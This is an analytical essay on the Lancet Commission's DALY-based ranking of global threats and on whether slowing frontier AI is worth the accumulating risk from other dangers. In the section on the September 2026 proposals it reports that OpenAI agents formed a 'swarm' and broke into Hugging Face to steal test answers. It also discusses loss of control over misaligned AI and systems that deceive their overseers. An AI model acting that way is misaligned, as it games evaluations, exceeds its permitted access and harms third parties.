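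The commissioners left out mirror life for a different reason. Nobody has made such organisms yet, so they thought it too early to quantify the danger, according to Dockrill (2026) in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*. But nobody has built a superintelligence either, and CNN notes that the estimates for AI are theoretical because no malicious AI event of global magnitude has occurred. The commissioners probably included AI because forecasters had already put probabilities on it. If so, a new danger can be left out simply because nobody has asked forecasters about it.

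Cribb (2026) reports in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* that the commissioners left out plastics, pesticides and heavy metals because they could not yet make reliable predictions about them. Biodiversity loss is not among the 17 threats, and it is unclear whether the commissioners considered it. It would have had trouble passing the data test, and some of its harm would appear under other threats, such as childhood malnutrition and natural pandemics. The list also has no separate entry for diseases that people engineer without AI.

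### Obesity and nuclear war in one unit

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) add the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill, with each year of illness multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). If people can expect to live to 85, someone who dies at 45 loses 40 DALYs, and someone who lives for 20 years with an illness weighted at 0.2 loses four. Unlike a count of deaths, DALYs are higher for the death of a child of five than for that of a man of ninety, and they include people who survive in poor health.

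Murray's institute coordinates the Global Burden of Disease study, which has measured the world's ill health for more than three decades. Its paper *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025) covers 204 countries and territories. The Commission used data from this study series to forecast that disease and injury will cause about 246 billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100 if current trends continue. COVID-19 caused about half a billion, so the forecast is equivalent to roughly 500 such pandemics.

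DALYs have a great advantage over the World Economic Forum's seven-point scale because they have no upper limit. Human extinction would cause hundreds of times as many DALYs as COVID-19 did.

After obesity, the largest avoidable losses come from low educational attainment and income inequality. Better schooling reduces the burden partly by making people healthier and partly, Dockrill reports, by slowing population growth. Some of the DALYs it averts therefore belong to people who are never born, and it is odd to count these alongside DALYs averted by curing a patient.

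The lost years of health also cannot be added up across threats, because the same illness may count under several of them. A stroke, for example, could count under obesity, high blood pressure and smoking.

### What each figure measures

The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes the measure as "cumulative expected amenable" disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) from 2025 to 2100, where "amenable" losses are those that policy could prevent. The commissioners calculated the figure for each threat as the difference between a plausible best future and a plausible worst one.

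The figures below for AI, nuclear conflict and climate change come from The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years*. The obesity figure comes from Dockrill, the conventional war figure from Cribb, and the health aid estimate from Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future*.

| Threat | Reported figure | What it measures |
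|---|---|---|
| Obesity, with poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 billion DALYs | Difference between best and worst futures |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion DALYs | Avoidable loss, allowing for probability |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion DALYs, 133 million deaths | Avoidable loss, allowing for probability |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion DALYs | Difference between 4.4 °C and 1.8 °C of warming |
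| Cuts in health aid | Up to 1.5 billion DALYs | Loss in a scenario of severe cuts |
| Conventional war | 81 million deaths | Total forecast, including deaths nobody could prevent |

Press accounts give different figures for obesity. CNN says it is about the same as the 10.4 billion for AI, whereas Dockrill and Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, both put it at about 23 billion. Dockrill's figure includes poor diet and lack of exercise, so CNN may have been comparing AI with excess weight alone.

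Accounts of the billion-DALY test also differ. Anderson reports that Kanem, at the launch, applied it to the losses forecast "in the reference scenario", meaning all the DALYs a threat will cause on current trends. Dockrill applies it only to the avoidable DALYs. A disease that caused five billion DALYs in both the best and the worst future would pass Kanem's version of the test but score zero on Dockrill's.

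The climate figure is hard to compare with those for AI and nuclear war. It is the difference in lost years of health between two levels of warming, apparently with no allowance for how likely each is. The higher level, 4.4 °C, is well above the 3 °C that the central banks' scenario projects under current policies, so the figure overstates the loss that further emissions cuts would probably prevent. But it covers only harms such as heat, air pollution, malnutrition, floods and storms. The Tribune reports that it does not yet reflect how climate change worsens other threats, for example through migration. It would therefore exclude the harm from a nuclear war that began over water or food.

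### From a small probability to billions of lost years

The figure of 9.35 billion DALYs for nuclear war is an expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The actual loss will probably be different, since it will be zero if there is no nuclear war and could be far larger than 9.35 billion if there is one.

To illustrate with round numbers, if AI killed 8 billion people and each lost 40 healthy years, the loss would be 320 billion DALYs. According to Anderson, the Commission's report puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4% (the superforecasters) or 3% (the AI experts), both from the 2022 tournament. Cribb gives a collective estimate of 10%, which matches neither group. For a lesser AI catastrophe, the table assumes 800 million deaths, the tournament's minimum.

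| Illustration | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 0.4% | 3% |
| Expected loss from extinction | 1.3 billion DALYs | 9.6 billion DALYs |
| Chance of a lesser catastrophe | 1.7% | 9% |
| Expected loss from a lesser catastrophe | 0.5 billion DALYs | 2.9 billion DALYs |
| Total | 1.8 billion DALYs | 12.5 billion DALYs |

In the Commission's unit, AI is about level with climate change under the superforecasters' forecasts and more than six times as large under the experts'. The Commission's 10.4 billion is much closer to the experts' total, but that does not show whose forecasts it preferred, because it may have used different assumptions about deaths and about how much of the risk policy could remove. The totals above assume that policy could remove all of it. The Commission acknowledges a "wide divergence" among forecasters, which a single figure like 10.4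 billion does not reflect.

The nuclear figures equal about 70 DALYs per death, more than most people have left to live. They probably include illness and hunger among survivors, and studies of this kind usually measure lost years against a long ideal lifespan. Both totals for AI would be three-quarters higher if they used 70 DALYs per death instead of 40.

Very different risks can also have the same expected death toll. A toll of 133 million could come from a 13% chance of a war that kills one billion people, a 2.7% chance of one that kills five billion, or a 1.7% chance of one that kills everyone. Humanity might recover in the first two cases. The commissioners had little basis for choosing among these possibilities, because the forecasts they used ranged from no deaths to fewer than 5,000 survivors.

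### Two threats with "extinction potential"

The Commission partly makes up for this by arranging the threats in a pyramid. At the top are nuclear conflict and malicious use of AI, the only two on the list that it thinks could cause extinction by 2100. The other 15 are "major catastrophic threats", and below them is a wider range of diseases and risks. Obesity, for example, ranks above nuclear war in lost years of health but below it in the pyramid.

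An editorial in *The Lancet* says that either nuclear war or the malicious use of AI, though unlikely, would inflict "an apocalypse on humanity" (quoted in Common Dreams, *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, 2026). To show that the nuclear risk is "not hypothetical", the commissioners cite 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. Like the near misses of October 1962, these incidents are evidence of how a war might start, but they don't show whether anyone would survive it.

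The heading "malicious use" is misleading because the Commission groups several different dangers under it. People might use AI to design new diseases, bring down governments or wreck the financial system. The last danger it describes is loss of control over an "agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning a misaligned AI that can do most intellectual work and acts by itself. Such a system might adopt intermediate goals that lead it to disempower or kill people, even if nobody used it maliciously.

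This matters for policy because screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder for a terrorist to build a virus with AI's help, but does much less about a system its developers can no longer control. A minister who read only the list of 17 threats could reasonably conclude that the problem was people misusing AI. The tournament's forecasts covered extinction from AI in general, so the probabilities the Commission relied on also cover more than its heading describes.

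### Nobody born after 2100

Ending the count in 2100 lowers the total for climate change more than for any other threat. The Tribune reports that health losses would keep growing after that date without sharp cuts in emissions, and Cribb adds that the commissioners regard climate change as an extinction risk only in later centuries. The 1.89 billion figure excludes all of this later harm. If avoidable losses reached 50 million DALYs a year by 2100 (an invented figure) and stayed there, another century would add five billion.

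A later end date would by itself make little difference to how extinction is counted. A DALY is a year of health lost by a living person, so none would accrue after extinction. Human extinction in 2050 would even prevent most of the illness in the Commission's baseline forecast, although it would not be an improvement.

The Commission would have to extend the count past 2100 and include people who are never born. Suppose that 8 billion people would otherwise be alive in every year after 2100, and that each year without them counts as 8 billion lost DALYs. A 3% chance of extinction then adds 0.24 billion to the expected loss for each extra year. Starting from the 9.6 billion in the illustration, AI would overtake obesity's 23.1 billion if the count ran to about 2156. With a 0.4% chance of extinction, the count would have to run to about 2780. This assumes that obesity adds nothing after 2100,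 because later governments could still deal with it but could not reverse an extinction.

The Commission's figures do not count the loss of all later generations, which was the loss that mattered most to Parfit. This omission is defensible for a medical commission, because health ministries serve people who exist or soon will, and forecasts of disease in the year 2300 would be worthless.

### A list that is not meant to be a ranking

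*The Lancet* set up the Commission to "catalyse international, regional, and national actions", not to rank threats, according to its editorial, quoted by CNN. Ranking them calls for caution because the threats overlap, and because the figure for obesity draws on decades of medical data while the one for AI draws on none. The order would also differ by region, since obesity and poor mental health do more of the damage in rich regions and low educational attainment does more in poor ones. Nearly 70% of the harm from cuts in health aid would fall on sub-Saharan Africa.

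But once a commission has measured several threats in the same unit, anyone can sort them, and the pyramid already ranks them in a way. Publishing a range for each threat would be more useful. For AI, the illustration above runs from 1.8 billion to 12.5 billion DALYs, so readers would see that its place on the list depends on whose forecasts they believe.

Vlădescu (2026), in the Romanian newspaper article *Cele mai grave amenințări la adresa omenirii, stabilite de Comisia Lancet*, questions the Commission's competence, mocking its members as prophets of the apocalypse who have strayed from medicine into AI, climate and finance. One commissioner, the epidemiologist Ibrahim Abubakar, has responded to the charge of scaremongering. He says in HotNews.ro's *Omenirea riscă să dispară în următorii 75 de ani*, which relays an article in *The Guardian*, that the aim is to show leaders where action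 can make a difference. His response does not address the complaint about expertise. That complaint has some force for AI, since the commissioners had to rely on other people's probability estimates, but it is much weaker for climate change, whose effects on health are a medical subject.

The borrowed probabilities are also four years old. Anderson contrasts them with the estimate of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and wrote in September 2026 that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. In the illustration, a 10% chance of extinction counts as 32 billion DALYs, which would put AI well ahead of obesity. This is one person's estimate, though, and many forecasters would think it far too high.

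The Commission proposes a permanent monitor to keep the list up to date. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, CSIS's summary of an interview with Murray, describes an annual review, which could add newer forecasts for AI and perhaps a first estimate for mirror life. The commissioners also want governments to invest more in new technology and to build health systems that are ready for these threats.

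## AI and timing: whether to slow AI while other dangers accumulate

The Lancet Commission estimated the harm from each threat separately, but the arrival of superintelligence could change all the other threats. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could help them prevent pandemics, avoid wars and repair the climate, but one that escaped their control could end any chance of doing so. Slowing AI might make the good outcome more likely, but the other dangers would continue in the meantime. In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company asked his own industry to slow down, which made the risks of delay a practical question.

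### The proposals of September 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published his proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons for it. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Common Dreams, about 1,200 OpenAI agents set up an improvised message board and called themselves a swarm, and some of them then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

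Amodei wants to slow AI progress, not stop it, and his plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with countries such as China. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make models safer. He saw little point in a pause in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then.

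Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei. Hassabis had proposed an industry body to test models before release, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026).

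Governments were less receptive. Asked about slowing down, President Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins", and Vice President JD Vance called companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. China's *Global Times* described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper had some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

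On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or testing method. It may make AI development more careful, but it doesn't limit its speed.

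In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect its lead. That is a good reason to have somebody else write the rules, but it leaves open whether slowing down would reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in November that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejects a complete pause, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes careful companies can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts the last point without arguing for it. If Mowshowitz is right, an extra year or two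 may be far too little time.

### State risks and transition risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that delay affects differently. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. Each year that nuclear arsenals exist brings another chance of nuclear war, and each year without a defence against asteroids brings another chance of an impact. A transition risk, which Bostrom called a step risk, comes from making a change once. The standard example is creating the first superintelligence. If it is safe, humanity does not have to take that particular risk again.

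Delaying AI always adds to state risk, the danger that builds up the longer the world stays exposed to threats such as nuclear war. Delay reduces transition risk, the danger of the move to advanced AI itself, only if people use the time to prepare.

AI can pose both kinds of risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of running today's models, which continues every month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. A slowdown by itself would make AI slightly more dangerous, so the benefit has to come from safety research.

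### What a year of delay costs

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the gain in AI safety from delaying superintelligence with the rise in other risks. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to bring that chance close to zero. If they made steady progress, each year of delay would reduce AI risk by about 1 percentage point.

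This 1% means one percentage point a year, so the risk of catastrophe falls from 50% to 49% and then to 48%. If he had meant 1% of the remaining risk, the risk would fall by only half a point in the first year and would still be about 30% after 50 years.

McAleese took the other dangers from Toby Ord's table. The yearly figures below divide Ord's estimates for the century by 100.

| Danger | Existential risk per century | Added by a year's delay |
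|---|---|---|
| Natural dangers, including pandemics | 0.02% | 0.0002 points |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.001 points |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.001 points |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | 0.001 points |
| All of the above | 0.3% | 0.003 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.033 points |
| Engineered pandemics and other new human-made dangers, except AI | 8% | 0.08 points |

A year of delay therefore removes one percentage point of AI risk and adds about 0.003 points of risk from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage, a ratio of about 300 to one. Delay would still reduce total risk even if Ord has greatly underestimated nuclear war. If its existential risk were 10% per century, a hundred times his figure, a year's delay would add about 0.1 points, a tenth of the reduction in AI risk.

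The gain of one point a year is much less certain, because nobody has measured how quickly research makes superintelligence safer. McAleese also treats every year of research as equally useful, but according to Amodei's argument about 2023, a year spent studying capable models may be as useful as many years spent studying weak ones.

Including engineered disease makes the comparison closer. On Ord's figures, it adds ten times as much risk per year as nature, nuclear war and environmental damage combined. That risk may not be spread evenly over the century, because much of it could arrive suddenly, when it becomes easy for a small group to make a deadly virus. If the century's entire 3.3% risk fell within three years, each of those years would carry 1.1 percentage points. Delaying a superintelligence that could have prevented the attack would then add slightly more risk than it removed.

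Some people therefore favour building superintelligence before other dangerous technologies arrive, so that it can protect humanity from them. McAleese objects mainly that hurrying leaves less time to make the superintelligence safe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. For example, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and improve vaccines while AI companies slowed down. Slowing AI might also slow the biological danger, because part of it comes from AI helping people to design pathogens.

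### The break-even point

For humanity to reach a safe future, it has to survive the wait and then survive the launch of superintelligence. Let h be the chance that another danger destroys humanity's future during a year of waiting. Let p be the chance that AI does so if people launch it now, and q the lower chance if they launch it a year later. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − p, and waiting succeeds with probability (1 − h)(1 − q). When the yearly changes are small, waiting is better if

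(p − q) / (1 − p) > h.

On McAleese's own figures, the break-even point is (50% − 49%) / 50%, or 2% a year, so delay is worthwhile unless the other dangers add up to more than that. He put it at about 1% because he compared the two risks directly. But a pandemic that destroyed civilisation during the wait would only make a difference in futures where AI would have gone well, which on his assumptions is half of them.

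*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses the same condition but assumes that AI risk falls by a fixed proportion, k, each year. Waiting is then worthwhile until AI risk falls to h / (h + k). If research cuts AI risk by 10% a year (k) and other dangers carry a 0.1% extinction risk a year (h), the threshold is about 1%. If AI risk starts at 50%, humanity should wait about 39 years.

The second set of numbers changes only the background risk. A government that fears nuclear war might put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year. It should then launch AI once the AI risk falls to about 9%, which would take 17 years. Publishing a new safety method could therefore increase the danger. If the method cut AI risk from 15% to 5%, the government would launch at once, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was 1%.

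Both sets of numbers depend on the assumptions that one decision-maker chooses the date and that a successful superintelligence ends all other risk. In practice, whoever waits may lose to a rival, so Gan adds a deadline. His scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development goes ahead at full speed, and thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

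In Gan's scenario, the leading company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path up to 12 months late. Because its computing power has quadrupled in a year, it can follow that path with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. In a version that uses all the spare capacity for safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is considerably less productive than the scenario assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

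But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can both keep the monthly risk near 1% and finish within a year of the original date. Regulators would have to choose between a higher risk and a longer delay, and write the rules before they knew how productive the research was.

A longer delay requires rivals to stop too, and a mutual pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a 24-month mutual pause reduces the probability of global catastrophe from 80% to 6.7%, but the time a rival would need to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six. In the baseline model, a proposed 36-month pause can last only until about month 19. These percentages depend on assumed levels of danger, so they are much better evidence of how an agreement weakens than of how dangerous AI is.

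### Bostrom's case for a shorter wait

In 2014 Bostrom thought that state risks were low compared with the risk from AI, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*. That view favours waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is much less favourable to delay because it considers what would be best for people who are already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The surgery might kill the patient immediately, but the disease will kill the patient if they wait too long.

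His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. It also assumes that a successful superintelligence would end ageing, so that people would die only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%, so the result depends heavily on an enormous medical gain.

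The break-even formula helps explain why Bostrom favors a shorter wait. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is 25 times the extinction risk in the first example above. If AI risk still falls by 10% a year, the threshold rises to about 20%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% falls from 39 years to nine. Deaths from old age are not an extinction risk for humanity, because other people replace those who die, but they are as final as extinction for the individuals.

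In Bostrom's more detailed models, it is usually best to wait a few months or years before launching AI. The wait is shorter if safety research is very slow, because waiting gains little, or very fast, because the risk soon becomes low. It is longest when the pace of research is in between. In his basic model, valuing distant years of life less also lengthens the wait, because the centuries of extra life that AI might bring count for less.

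He thinks the best time to pause may be when companies have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet released it widely. Researchers could then test the real system and use its abilities to make it safer, so a month of research would achieve more than it would have earlier. He calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Like Amodei's plan, it postpones the pause until the models are worth studying. But it requires people to recognise the dangerous point before they pass it, and to keep control of a system that may already be able to deceive them.

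A badly designed pause could also do harm. Bostrom's examples include research moving to secret military projects and a temporary pause becoming a permanent ban. Another is that chips keep improving during the pause, which would make progress suddenly much faster once development resumed. A pause that came too early could discredit a later one.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the calculation counts only people who are already alive and leaves out consent. He says in *Full speed ahead!* that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed in exchange for a very long life. He fears that politicians or company heads will treat the calculation as advice.

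Bostrom replies in the forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that counting only existing people is not his overall view. He thinks their interests are one part of a more complicated moral view, and he wants to know what that part implies. That is a fair reason to study the question, but his 97% is the risk at which average life expectancy breaks even, not an acceptable level of risk. Counting future generations, as Parfit did, would favour a much longer wait.

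### How soon, and what happens to slow dangers

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported in November that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed about 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

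These are large changes in a few months, and they make superintelligence within a decade a serious possibility. But Anthropic used ratings from its own models, and both companies benefit if investors believe that progress is fast. OpenAI's agents succeeded only 25% of the time at writing code for running models. The work left to people can also limit how much research speeds up. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast.

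Early superintelligence would change how much weight slow dangers deserve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the argument that people can leave most later problems to superintelligence. On this argument, an aligned superintelligence can solve those problems better than we can, while a misaligned one will probably destroy everything that any preparations we had made were meant to save.

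An invented example shows how much this argument might lower estimates of climate damage after 2050. Suppose superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by then. If it arrives, there is a 20% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, after which climate damage no longer matters, a 60% chance that it cuts the damage by four-fifths, and a 20% chance that rapid growth and conflict increase the damage by half. The expected damage is then about 35% lower than it would have been without superintelligence, which is a substantial reduction but leaves most of the reason for cutting emissions.

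Superintelligence would also reduce some dangers more than others. If it arrived in 2050, it could not prevent a famine in 2040, and it might be unable to bring back a lost species or regrow an ice sheet within a human lifetime. Minor, reversible harms are the best ones to leave until later. War between great powers is one of the worst dangers to postpone, because it could affect how carefully people build the superintelligence they are relying on. Slowing AI also makes it more valuable to deal with slow dangers now, since people will have to live with them for longer without its help.

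### Whether AI will solve the other problems

AI already has useful applications against climate change, and two studies have compared the emissions these could save with the emissions from AI's electricity use. In 2025 the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* reported that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. It projected that in 2035 data centres would emit 300 million to 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, while widespread use of existing AI applications, such as making factories and power grids more efficient, could save about 1.4 billion tonnes.

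The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues were more optimistic in *Green and intelligent*, also from 2025. They estimated that by 2035 AI could cut emissions from electricity, passenger cars, and meat and dairy by 3.2 billion to 5.4 billion tonnes a year. They expected data centres to emit 0.4 billion to 1.6 billion tonnes, at most half the lowest estimated saving.

AI will probably be able to save more emissions than it causes, but the savings are less certain than the emissions. A data centre uses electricity as soon as it is running, whereas the savings depend on millions of companies and households changing what they do. Some of Stern's savings, for example, require people to switch from meat and dairy to substitutes that AI has helped to improve. The International Energy Agency warns that nothing currently ensures widespread adoption, and that the savings could be marginal without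 it. Cheaper energy and transport could also lead people to use more of both, which would offset some of the savings.

In conservation, AI mostly helps people see what is happening. In 2018 Mohammad Sadegh Norouzzadeh and colleagues trained a program to identify animals in 3.2 million photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. It could label 99.3% of the photographs as accurately as human volunteers, which would save more than 17,000 hours of work. Similar programs can detect chainsaws in sound recordings or new clearings in satellite images. This gives conservationists more time to protect animals.

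But better information does not make a government act on it. Brazil's space agency has monitored the Brazilian Amazon by satellite for decades. Yearly deforestation there fell from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to about 4,600 in 2012, when the government combined satellite alerts with fines and new protected areas. It rose to about 13,000 in 2021 after a later government weakened enforcement, even though the satellite monitoring was no worse.

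Many obstacles to reducing nuclear and climate risk are similar. Governments already know how to count warheads and generate electricity without burning coal, but some gain from not doing these things. A superintelligence might design better agreements or make clean energy so cheap that objections disappear. But it might also give one country such a large advantage that the country no longer sees a need for agreements.

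### Money and attention

Some organisations have already acted on the view that AI should take priority over other dangers. In April 2025, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. It had previously given more equal attention to several dangers, including pandemics and nuclear war. Earlier that year, the American funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety.

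This shift makes sense for people who accept Ord's estimates and expect superintelligence soon, because AI safety work is most valuable before superintelligence arrives. But someone who takes a job in AI safety cannot spend those years developing vaccines. If every adviser used the same forecasts, they could all neglect the same danger. Forecasters in the tournament disagreed widely, which is a good reason to keep some people working on each danger.

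It is hard to measure how much money AI has drawn away from other dangers. Nuclear security, for example, lost much of its philanthropic funding when the MacArthur Foundation withdrew, but the foundation did not move that money to AI safety. Climate change is a much larger field, so even a big increase in spending on AI safety need not take much from it.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a separate complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading falsehoods and making biased decisions. In three experiments, about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present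 harms, which remained their greater concern.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a ministry or foundation has a fixed budget and a parliament has limited time for new laws. The experiments also compared two sets of worries about AI, and did not test whether reading about superintelligence makes people care less about nuclear war, climate change or the loss of species.
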